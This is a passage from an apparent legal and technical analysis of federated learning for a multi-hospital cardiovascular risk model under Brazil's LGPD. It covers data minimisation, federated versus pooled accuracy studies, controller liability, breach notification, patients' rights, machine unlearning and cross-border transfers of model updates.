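The necessity principle also applies to how many people's data a project uses. The ANPD opened its public consultation on AI, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025, by asking how developers could reconcile the principle with training that often requires massive quantities of personal data, and which safeguards would help. It received contributions from 124 participants, of whom half were individuals, a quarter were companies and 3% were public institutions.

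The ANPD's note on the responses describes two main readings of the necessity principle. On the restrictive reading, large-scale training is incompatible with the principle. On the pragmatic reading, a developer may use large volumes of data if it has a legitimate purpose and adequate safeguards. Some contributors wanted to reinterpret the principle so that developers could collect more. One contributor argued that a controller can process a great deal of data and still satisfy the principle if it uses only what a defined purpose requires. The note lists as common ground that possible future use in AI does not by itself justify storing data.

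Contributors suggested anonymised or synthetic data, impact assessments and access controls, but disagreed about whether any of these should be compulsory. The note does not list federated learning among the safeguards under this question. It also does not state how many people held each view or what the agency's own position is.

The pragmatic reading fits the statute better, because Article 6 defines the minimum in relation to the purpose. But that reading alone would let any developer claim to need all the data. Some contributors, citing the LGPD's accountability principle, proposed that organisations document why the volume of data they use is technically justified. The five hospitals could do this by training on 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and then all 100,000 patients and comparing the C-statistics. If the results stopped improving at 50,000, the hospitals would need another reason to use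 the rest.

The hospitals might have a reason to use the larger sample. It includes more people from small groups, for whom the model would otherwise be unreliable. It also makes each patient's contribution harder to isolate and lets the hospitals add noise with less loss of accuracy. But the 50,000 patients left out of a smaller sample would face no risk from the training.

The hospitals can also limit the number of training rounds. Wichmann and colleagues checked their model after each round, saw no noticeable improvement after about five, and trained for only five. If the cardiovascular model behaved the same way, the hospitals would send the company 25 updates instead of 100.

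### Whether a good federated model makes pooling unnecessary

A federated model that works well could be evidence against building a central database. Under Recital 39 of the GDPR's preamble, organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The LGPD has no such sentence, but Alberton Junior (2023) reads its adequacy and necessity principles through the doctrine of proportionality, which usually includes a comparison with less intrusive measures that would serve the aim equally well. The ANPD reasoned similarly in the Paraná schools case, where teachers could take attendance by hand. If the hospitals could build an equally good model without copying records, copying them would need some other justification.

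The argument requires a fair comparison between federated and central training. Tertulino's SAEB study, with 2,087,904 ninth-grade records, is the largest Brazilian attempt at one. The models predicted whether a pupil scored above the median in mathematics, so guessing would be right about half the time. A central model trained on 80% of the records correctly classified 63.96% of the remaining pupils. For federated training, Tertulino chose 50 schools at random and treated each as a participant. The federated model reached 61.23% in its best round, and Tertulino presents the difference of 2.73 percentage points as the accuracy lost in exchange for privacy.

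Federation may explain little of that difference. The central model used decision trees, while the federated one was a neural network. The central model also learned from 1.67 million pupils, and the federated one only from those at the 50 schools. If each school had 200 ninth-graders, that would be 10,000 pupils, or 0.6% as many. Tertulino did not train the same network centrally on the same 50 schools, which would have isolated the effect of federation. Tertulino also picked the best round by its score on the test pupils, which favors the federated model. After the final round, that model scored 60.32%, 3.64 points below the central one.

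The study may show more about how much data is needed than about where it should be kept. A model trained on a small fraction of the pupils came within four points of one trained on nearly all of them, so the purpose may not have required two million records. Tertulino suggests using the model to direct funding to schools with many pupils at risk, and school averages of income and parental education might be enough for that. The paper describes central training as legally unfeasible under the LGPD, yet Tertulino did it with records that the government publishes. Training on schools' internal files would raise harder legal questions.

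The first version of Tertulino and Almeida's study also compared central decision trees with a federated neural network. In a revision dated 30 November 2026, they withdrew all the earlier figures and compared identical networks over ten runs each. The model predicted whether a student would answer at least 70% of later questions on a skill correctly. The data came from an American mathematics tutoring platform in 2009–2010, so the study is only indirect evidence about Brazil.

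The central network had an AUC of 0.788, against 0.777 for the federated one. Allowing for chance variation in which students were tested, the drop in AUC was plausibly between 0.004 and 0.019. The two networks chose the same next skill to practise for 89% of students. A plain logistic regression performed almost equally well either way, with an AUC of 0.780 centrally and 0.779 when federated.

The revision also shows how easily a comparison can mislead. With settings not adjusted for federated training, the network's AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.630, a loss about thirteen times as large. A company that preferred a central database could run such a test and report that federated learning doesn't work. A regulator should therefore ask whether the company tuned the federated model as carefully as the central one.

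Wichmann and colleagues studied patients, so their work is more relevant to hospitals, but they compared federated models with models that each hospital trained alone. They used data on 17,022 patients from all five regions of Brazil, collected between March and August 2020, to predict which COVID-19 patients would die in hospital. Each hospital set aside data from 20% of its patients for testing.

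| Model | Average change in AUC from federating | Hospitals where the average AUC improved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.002 | 9 of 21 |
| Neural network | +0.060 | not given |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | +0.053 | 16 of 21 |

Most of the gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest, with 86 patients, improved by 0.37 with the random forest, but it had only about 17 test patients, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.09 to 0.63). For most hospitals, the interval included zero. At one state hospital in Goiás, the federated neural network was 0.088 worse than the local one.

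Without a model trained on pooled data for comparison, these results cannot show that pooling is unnecessary. The results do support the small hospitals' claim that they need to learn from other hospitals' patients. At the two largest hospitals, locally trained logistic regression and neural networks did slightly better than the federated versions. Those hospitals would therefore struggle to show that sending updates was necessary for their own patients' care, by the same reasoning that counts against pooling. They could still take part to help smaller hospitals, but would have to tell patients that this was the purpose.

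Studies from other countries make the missing comparison. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* compares all three approaches for measuring lower spine and pelvic angles from medical images. The table gives the average error, in degrees, for one of these angles.

| Hospital | Trained alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
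| BCN (larger data set) | 5.87 | 5.05 | 6.86 |
| BOR (larger data set) | 6.51 | 4.87 | 6.55 |
| IST (fewer images) | 11.14 | 5.42 | 5.15 |
| MAD (fewer images) | 16.49 | 6.93 | 7.04 |

The errors varied so much from patient to patient that the small differences between federated and pooled training mean little. The two hospitals with few images clearly needed the others, but did about as well with federated training as with pooled images. The Chinese sepsis study likewise found almost no difference between federated and pooled training. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which covers two centres in one American hospital group, reports that federated models performed about as well as the best local model at each centre for nearly every complication.

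This evidence makes it harder for the hospitals to claim that a model with twelve common predictors requires a central database, but it does not establish how large a loss in performance they must accept. Tertulino and Almeida treat an AUC difference of 0.01 as the smallest that matters, but they made that judgment about recommending exercises. The results with noise in the Swedish registry study showed that a small drop in AUC can come with many more missed patients, so hospitals should also compare the number of patients missed.

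The hospitals could not run the comparison on their own data without first creating the database they hoped to avoid. But the public hospital could get a partial answer on its own by dividing its 40,000 patients into five artificial hospitals, training one model on the divided records and another on all of them together, and comparing the results. It should divide the patients unevenly, for instance by neighbourhood or age, because five random groups would be much more alike than five real hospitals.

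### Errors and bias when nobody can see all the records

The company might argue that accuracy is not the only reason to pool records, because a central database lets engineers check the data. Article 6 of the LGPD gives this argument some support, since it guarantees people that data about them will be accurate, clear, relevant and up to date, as the purpose requires. The AEPD briefing warns against confusing that guarantee with the quality of a training set. For example, anonymisation can make individual values inaccurate and still leave the data good enough for training.

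The reverse can also happen. Suppose Hospital B records cholesterol in millimoles per litre and the other four use milligrams per decilitre. A patient's value of 5.2 at Hospital B is accurate and equivalent to about 200 elsewhere, but a model that treats both values as being in the same unit will learn false patterns. An engineer would notice the difference at once in a central table, but in a federation the company sees only the updates and could miss it.

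Hospitals could avoid this error by rescaling each value against their own average before training. But that would erase real differences, because a patient with average cholesterol for a high-risk region would look the same as one with average cholesterol for another region. The briefing instead recommends that all sites prepare and scale their data in the same way.

Agreeing on definitions takes work. Wichmann and colleagues' paper lists neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as a predictor in the text, but its table of variables defines that predictor as the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes. The count is normally in the thousands and the ratio in single digits, so a hospital that supplied the wrong one would distort the model. The team sent every hospital the same data preparation software, which makes such mistakes less likely, but still lists missing values and differences in data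 collection as limitations.

*LLM-Assisted Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Public Health* describes a project that prepared hospital records from Austria, Germany and Brazil for predicting serious cardiovascular events. Even with international coding standards, matching medication and laboratory data took extensive manual work and clinical expertise. The team would still have had to do that work with a central database, but one group of experts could have examined the results side by side.

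The AEPD briefing lists ways to check quality without pooling data, and most of them give up some privacy. Each hospital could send summary statistics, such as its average cholesterol, which would expose the unit error and reveal almost nothing about any of 10,000 patients. The hospitals could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding entries their data sets share without exchanging the sets. The company could also test whether adding a hospital's update improves the global model, or measure how far each update moves the weights. Both tests require seeing each hospital's update, which secure aggregation hides. An unusual update may also come from either bad data or, as at Hospital C, unusual patients.

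Each hospital can check for some kinds of harm by itself. Wichmann and colleagues compared the federated neural network with the local model on the Goiás hospital's test patients and found that the federated network was worse. Hospital C could do the same and refuse to use the global model if it performed worse. This comparison wouldn't reveal whether the model failed a particular group within the hospital, and a hospital with 17 test patients could detect only very large differences.

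To check whether the model misses more heart attacks among Black or Indigenous patients, the hospitals need to know patients' race, even if the model doesn't use it. The necessity principle allows this if checking for bias is a defined purpose and the hospitals use race only for that. Because race is sensitive data, the hospitals also need a legal ground in Article 11 for the check.

A central database makes it possible to check a model for racial bias but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Tertulino writes that the central SAEB model has no significant bias because its errors were fairly evenly balanced. But Tertulino compared errors between pupils above and below the median score, not between racial groups, although the same table included every pupil's answers about race.

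In a federation, each hospital would count the heart attacks that the model missed in each group and send the totals. For a group with three patients at Hospital C, this count could reveal who fell ill. Secure aggregation could hide it by revealing only the five hospitals' combined total. The hospitals might then learn that the model misses too many heart attacks among Indigenous patients, but not that most of the missed cases were at Hospital C.

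## Who is responsible, what patients can demand and when updates cross borders

If somebody recovers a patient's record from Hospital C's update and the patient loses a job over it, the patient will probably complain to the hospital, the only party they have dealt with. But the company chose the software and the number of training rounds. Under the LGPD, what each owes the patient depends mainly on who made the decisions about the processing.

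### Which decisions make a controller

The ANPD's non-binding *Guia Orientativo para Definições dos Agentes de Tratamento de Dados Pessoais* (2022) assigns roles separately for each operation, so one organisation can be the controller of one operation and the operator in another. A controller makes the essential decisions, such as the purpose, the legal ground, the kind of data and how long the processing lasts. An operator may choose software and equipment and work out security details without becoming a controller.

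| Decision | Essential under the guide? | Who makes it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| To build a heart-risk model and sell it | Yes, the purpose | Company |
| Which legal ground to rely on | Yes | Each hospital |
| To use twelve predictors and the outcome | Yes, the kind of data | Company proposes, hospitals accept |
| How long to keep the updates | Yes, the duration | Company |
| Which server and software to use | Normally not | Company |
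| Batch size and number of local steps | Normally not | Company |

The last row is debatable because batch size strongly affects how much an update reveals about a patient, even though it looks like a technical detail. The guide allows other decisions to be essential in a particular case, and batch size would be a good candidate.

The LGPD doesn't define joint control. The ANPD infers it from Article 42, on liability, and borrows the concept from Article 26 of the GDPR. Under that article, controllers that jointly determine the purposes and means of processing must divide their duties in a transparent arrangement. The ANPD has three tests, and a project must meet them all:

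1. More than one controller has power to decide about the processing.
2. They have a mutual interest in the same processing, based on purposes of their own.
3. They make common or convergent decisions about the purposes and essential elements.

Separate decisions converge when they complement each other so closely that the processing could not happen without both. The company decides to build the model, and Hospital C decides to give the software access to its records. Neither could train on those records without the other, so they look like joint controllers of the training at Hospital C.

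The company and the hospital may still be joint controllers even if the company wants a product and the hospital wants better care, because the product depends on the hospital's training. The guide rules out joint control when the parties' aims are distinct, but its example is a regulator, a civil society group and a consultancy that each use the same public data, and each of them could carry on if the others stopped.

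It is less clear whether the public hospital shares responsibility for the training at Hospital C. If the company offered each hospital the same protocol separately, the public hospital had no say in how Hospital C's patient data was used. If all five hospitals sat on a committee that chose the predictors and the retention period, each helped decide how every hospital's patient data was used. A committee would give Hospital C some influence over the project, but could also make it liable for mistakes at much larger hospitals.

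### A controller that never sees a record

The company can be a controller of records it cannot open. According to the ANPD, a controller need not process the data itself, because it is distinguished by its power to decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in a 2018 ruling on the administrator of a Facebook page, who received only anonymous visitor statistics but had influenced what Facebook collected to produce them. The Court held that joint responsibility does not require each party to have access to the personal data.

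The company would instead be an operator if the university hospital led the study, set the protocol and owned the model, while the company ran the server for a fee and deleted each update after use. Its role would resemble that of the marketing agency in one of the ANPD's examples, which suggests how to reach customers and picks the channels while two cosmetics firms decide on the campaign. If the company secretly kept the updates to improve another product, it would be acting outside its instructions, and Article 42 would treat it as a controller for the resulting damage.

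A software firm that only sold the hospitals a licence and received nothing from the training would be neither controller nor operator. A server contractor that handled only masked numbers and an anonymous total might argue the same, since an operator by definition processes personal data. It would still have a duty under Article 47, which, in the Presidency of the Republic's compiled text, requires anyone who takes part in a phase of the processing to keep the personal data secure, even after the processing ends.

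Jacquemin says the central coordinator may be a controller, joint controller or processor under the GDPR, and warns that the technical architecture alone is not enough to determine its role. Who runs the server is therefore poor evidence of that role, and minutes of the meeting where the predictors were chosen would be better.

### Who pays the patient

Article 42 makes controllers jointly liable if they were directly involved in the processing that caused the damage. If a court awards Hospital C's patient R$20,000 and finds the company 75% to blame, the patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which can then reclaim R$15,000 from the company if the company can pay. An operator shares this liability only if it broke data protection law or ignored the controller's lawful instructions.

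Patients would struggle to prove which update leaked or what an attacker did with it. A judge may therefore reverse the burden of proof when the claim is plausible or when the patient lacks the means to produce the evidence. Under Article 43, defendants have three defences: they did not carry out the processing, they broke no data protection rule, or the patient or a third party was solely to blame.

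The company probably couldn't rely on the first defence by arguing that the training ran on the hospital's computer. Accepting that argument would let a controller escape liability by having somebody else do the processing, which is hard to reconcile with the ANPD's definition. Blaming a hacker may not work either, because Article 44 holds a controller or operator responsible if its failure to take proper security measures caused the damage.

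The GDPR's rules on joint control are more explicit than the LGPD's. Under Article 26, joint controllers must make the essence of their arrangement available to the people concerned, who can exercise their rights against any of the controllers regardless of its terms. A Brazilian project could adopt this approach voluntarily by naming one contact point for patients and listing in the contract who answers requests, who reports incidents and who pays.

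Brauneck and colleagues repeat the advice that each participant should investigate every other participant's compliance before joining, but leave open whether this is realistic. With six parties, it probably is realistic, and it would be worth the effort because under joint liability Hospital C could have to pay for the company's carelessness.

### The duties that remain

An impact report describes the processing, its risks to people and the measures that reduce them. The GDPR requires one in advance when the risk is likely to be high. Article 38 of the LGPD appears weaker, since it lets the ANPD order a controller to produce a report. That report must describe at least the types of data, the method of collection, the security measures and the controller's analysis of them.

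The hospitals would be wise to write their data protection impact report before the first training round. It could record the results of the attacks on invented patients, the planned batch sizes and who can read each update. If they wait for an order from the ANPD, they will have to explain choices that nobody wrote down at the time.

Article 37 requires both controllers and operators to keep records of their processing. For this project, a useful log would list the software version, the columns the software read and the number of patients in each of the twenty rounds. It does not need to contain the updates, since storing them would add to the data that could be stolen.

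The security duty in Article 46 applies from the design stage, and Article 44 makes the techniques available at the time of processing one factor in assessing security. This could matter if a company leaves individual updates readable instead of using secure aggregation. For a model this small, the company could hardly argue that secure aggregation requires too much computation, although key management and dropped connections are real difficulties.

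Much of the detail is still missing. According to Machado and Vieira, as of 30 June 2026 ANPD staff were finishing the regulatory analysis for rules on impact reports and still working on the analysis for minimum security standards. A guide to what counts as high-risk processing was waiting for the board's approval.

### When only the updates leak

Under Article 48, the controller must tell the ANPD and the people affected about a security incident that may cause them significant risk or harm. The ANPD's 2024 incident regulation gives controllers three working days to do so. If a thief copied Hospital C's patient database, the hospital would know what was lost and whom to notify.

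If a thief copied the hundred updates from the company's server, the problem would be much harder. Article 48 does not apply to the updates if they are anonymised, but the hospitals would need evidence of anonymisation within days. If the updates are personal data, the notice must describe the data and the people involved. Hospital C might have to either alarm all 5,000 patients or identify the few whose unusual records an attacker could recover.

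The hospital is well placed to find those few, because it can run the published attacks on its own update and compare the output with its records. It should rehearse this, as three working days leave little time to set up the software. The company can't make the comparison, so the contract should require it to tell the hospitals at once, even if it considers the updates harmless.

Masks would change the outcome, because Article 48 directs the ANPD to consider, when judging how serious an incident is, whether the controller had made the data unintelligible to unauthorised people. A thief who took only masked numbers from the server would learn nothing about Hospital C unless they also obtained the masks.

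An intruder might also alter the model rather than copy data, and Article 46 covers unlawful alteration as well as unauthorised access. If the intruder controlled the server for ten rounds and sent out a rigged model, the hospitals' own computers would produce updates that reveal patient data, and there would be no missing file to alert anyone. To detect this, each hospital would need to check the model it receives, for example by rejecting one whose weights have changed much more than in earlier rounds, though a careful attacker might still pass that check.

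### What the ANPD has enforced

The ANPD's record suggests that it is more likely to contact the hospitals after a breach or an unanswered letter than because of a flaw in their mathematics. Queiroz, using the agency's six-year figures, counts 70 inspections and 36 sanction proceedings since November 2020. The agency had concluded eight of the proceedings by October 2026. Twenty-one of the 36 were against organisations that had failed to answer its enquiries about whether they had a data protection officer and a channel for requests.

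Two of the open cases concern health. The ANPD is investigating the Instituto Saúde e Cidadania after an incident that exposed information on about 500,000 patients, and the city of Feira de Santana for publishing data on more than 600 people with HIV or other conditions. Both are conventional leaks of readable records, which federated learning is good at limiting. Neither investigation has established wrongdoing yet.

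The largest penalty is the R$153.7 million fine that the ANPD (2026) announced on 25 August 2026 against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for processing children's and adolescents' data without a valid legal ground. ByteDance could still appeal to the agency's board. The agency found five violations, including the company's failure to demonstrate that its protective measures worked. A hospital project that added noise to every update could likewise breach the accountability principle if nobody had measured the effect of the noise.

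Staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, so the low number of finished cases may be a poor predictor of the next six years.

### What patients can ask for

Article 9 entitles patients to know the purpose, form and duration of the processing, who the controller is and with whom it shares data. A notice that the hospital "uses data for research" would not cover a project with a company that sells the result. Patients should learn the company's name, that training takes place inside the hospital, and that updates leave it. If the updates are personal data, a patient can also ask which organisations received them.

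Under Article 19, the hospital must answer an access request either immediately in simplified form or within 15 days with a full statement. It can show the patient the thirteen values it used and the rounds in which it used them, but not the patient's share of an update, because the update's 500 numbers mix the effects of thousands of people.

The company usually can't tell whether a particular patient was in the training data. It should not collect names to answer patients' requests, because that would remove much of the protection the design offers. Article 18 lets an organisation explain why it can't act immediately, or state that it is not responsible for the data and identify who is. In a joint project, the company's best response is to pass the request to the right hospital.

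A patient can also have a wrong value corrected. If Hospital C recorded a blood pressure of 210 instead of 120, it must correct the record and tell the organisations it shared the data with, unless telling them is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company could not correct a single patient's value inside an old update, but the hospital could use the right value from the next round onwards.

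Patients can withdraw their consent at any time, free of charge. If a patient of Hospital C withdraws after round seven, the training up to then remains lawful, but the hospital must leave that patient's record out of round eight. Withdrawal alone does not undo the earlier rounds. The patient can also ask the hospital to delete the data it processed with consent.

The hospital would still keep the medical file, because Brazilian law requires it to retain records for at least twenty years and Article 16 allows it to keep data to meet legal obligations. It should delete the extra copy it prepared for training. Patients at the university hospital have no consent to withdraw, because that hospital relies on the research ground. They can object if the hospital breaks the law, and demand deletion of data that are excessive or unlawfully processed.

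The ANPD has not finished its rules on these rights. Its staff have published a regulatory impact analysis, but in mid-2026 Machado and Vieira reported that the board had not yet decided whether to open a public consultation on the draft.

### Removing a patient from a trained model

Deleting a row from Hospital C's training table doesn't change a model already trained on that row. Removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is called machine unlearning, or federated unlearning when several participants trained the model. This is difficult mainly because each training round builds on the last.

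In the first round of the five-hospital example, Hospital C contributed 0.020 to an average weight of 0.269. To remove that contribution, the company can subtract it and divide by 0.95, the other four hospitals' share of the records. The result, 0.249 / 0.95 = 0.262, is the average they would have produced without Hospital C. But all four started the second round from 0.269, so their own updates already reflect Hospital C's contribution. After twenty rounds, simple subtraction can't remove Hospital C's influence.

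Retraining the model without the patient's data is the only method certain to work. This would be extremely expensive for a large language model but may be practical for a small risk model. The logistic regression in the Swedish registry study trained in about 19 minutes. Getting all five hospitals online again and asking clinics to replace their copies would take more effort. The company could collect withdrawals and retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

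Other methods aim for an approximation. The company can store every past update, then replay the training without the departing participant and correct the stored updates with a little fresh training. This saves time, but the company must keep the updates that secure aggregation is meant to hide from it and that a cautious team would delete. A hospital can instead adjust the weights so that the model fits the patient's record less well, then train it normally to repair the damage to other predictions.

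Checking that approximate unlearning worked is difficult. The natural test is a membership inference attack, but for one patient among 100,000 the attack would probably fail even before the unlearning, so its failure afterward would not show that the unlearning worked. The approximation could be tested properly only against a fully retrained model, which would make the approximation unnecessary.

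Unlearning can also expose the person it is meant to protect. If the only patient with a rare disease withdraws, the model's weight for that disease might change from slightly above zero to exactly zero. A clinic that kept the old model could compare the two versions and learn that the patient who left had the disease.

Differential privacy is a partial substitute for removing a patient's influence from a trained model. With a small patient-level epsilon, the model is already close to what it would have been without any one patient's data. This protection weakens as more patients withdraw. If fifty do, the limit on their combined influence is fifty times the epsilon for one.

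The LGPD probably does not require unlearning in an ordinary case. Article 5 defines deletion as the exclusion of data "stored in a database", and five hundred averaged weights hardly fit that description. Article 16 also requires organisations to delete data after processing ends only as far as is technically possible within their activities.

The case for unlearning is stronger if the training was unlawful from the start, or if somebody can extract a patient's information from the model, since the model then contains personal data whatever its format. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a European regulator may, where proportionate, order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. In the TikTok case, the ANPD ordered ByteDance to delete the unlawfully collected data, and its announcement does not mention any model trained on them.

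Hospital B might have trained without valid consent, so the safer plan is to keep the ability to retrain. To do that, it would record which patients' data it used in each round and agree in advance who pays for a second training run.

### Reviewing a decision based on the score

Article 20 lets people request review of decisions that affect their interests and are made solely by automated processing. If an app automatically refuses a cardiology appointment to everyone with a risk score below 10%, a refused patient could ask the clinic to reconsider. The right does not cover a decision by a cardiologist who considers the score along with the rest of the file.

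The LGPD's original 2018 text gave people the right to have a natural person review automated decisions. The current text, settled in 2019, omits the reference to a natural person, so a clinic could argue that a second automated check is enough. That check would be of little use to a patient whose score is wrong because the model fits their region badly, since both checks might share the error.

The clinic must also explain the criteria behind the decision if the patient asks, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds them to protect trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. With twelve predictors, the clinic could show how the score would change if the patient's blood pressure were lower, provided its contract with the company allows that. Because the clinic made the decision, it is responsible for it even if the company holds the model's documentation.

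Federated training adjusts a model's weights but makes no decisions about the patients whose records it uses, so the right concerning automated decisions becomes relevant only when somebody applies the finished model. Brauneck and colleagues report a view that federated training as a whole counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, which seems to go too far. The ANPD's unfinished AI project is meant to clarify how Article 20 of the LGPD applies.

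### Sending updates abroad

Many cloud servers are outside Brazil. Article 33 allows personal data to leave the country only in the cases it lists, and the ANPD (2024) regulated several of them in Resolution 19 of 23 August 2024. According to Opice Blum's *Res. nº 19*, a law firm's summary, a transfer occurs when one controller or operator transmits personal data to another, shares the data with it or gives it access. The transfer is international when the data go to a foreign country or to an international organisation of which Brazil is a member.

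Sending an update to a foreign coordinator is therefore an international transfer if the update is personal data, but not if it is anonymised. Because the definition also refers to access, a transfer could occur even when no records move. If an engineer in another country logs in to Hospital C's server to repair the training software and can open the patient table, the hospital has given a foreign company access to 5,000 records, and a contract about updates alone would not cover that access.

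The same summary distinguishes transfer from international collection, in which an organisation abroad gathers data directly from the person. A foreign company that trained a model on Brazilians' watches would probably be collecting data internationally, because no Brazilian hospital would act as an intermediary. The LGPD would still apply to the company under Article 3.

A hospital that sends personal data abroad needs a legal ground for the processing and a separate basis for the transfer. *New ANPD Regulation International Data Transfers* (Semeraro and Montovani, 2024) lists the mechanisms that the ANPD resolution covers: adequacy decisions, standard clauses, clauses for a specific transfer, and binding rules within a corporate group. An adequacy decision recognises that another country protects data to a comparable standard.

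The research ground covers processing but not international transfers. Article 33 accepts some of the Article 7 grounds for transfers, such as legal obligations and contracts with the person, but not studies by a research body. The university hospital could therefore train its model lawfully but would have no basis for sending personal data to a server in the United States until it signed the standard clauses. Even with those clauses, Article 13 would bar it from passing data from public-health studies to third parties.

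Sending model updates to a server in Frankfurt is easier because the ANPD adopted Resolution 32 on 26 January 2026, which recognises the European Union's data protection as adequate. According to Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazil and the European Union mutually recognize adequacy in personal data protection*, organisations covered by the decision need no additional transfer mechanism. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Agency adopted Resolution No. 32* reports that the recognition also covers the European Economic Area. If the company then copied the updates from Frankfurt to an office in Texas, the decision would not cover that second transfer.

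The European Commission's matching decision on Brazil took effect on 28 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*. The law firm Kennedys stresses in *EU - Brazil adequacy decisions* that the two decisions are legally separate, so the end of one would not automatically end the other. Kanstinger reports that both cover transfers for research.

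The adequacy decisions have limits. The LGPD does not govern processing exclusively for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, so the Commission's finding gives no assurance about data used in that way. A Dutch hospital should also be careful if its Brazilian partner relies on the exemption for exclusively academic work, which removes most of the LGPD's protections. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) states that adequacy does not displace the GDPR where that law applies directly to an organisation in Brazil.

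If the Rotterdam site joined the five hospitals, updates could be sent in both directions between Brazil and the Netherlands without standard clauses. Each hospital would still need its own legal ground for the training, and the Brazilian ban on sharing health data for economic advantage would still apply to the company's product. If a hospital in Boston also joined, it would receive the global model after every round. The others would need to decide whether that model contained personal data before the first copy went to the United States.
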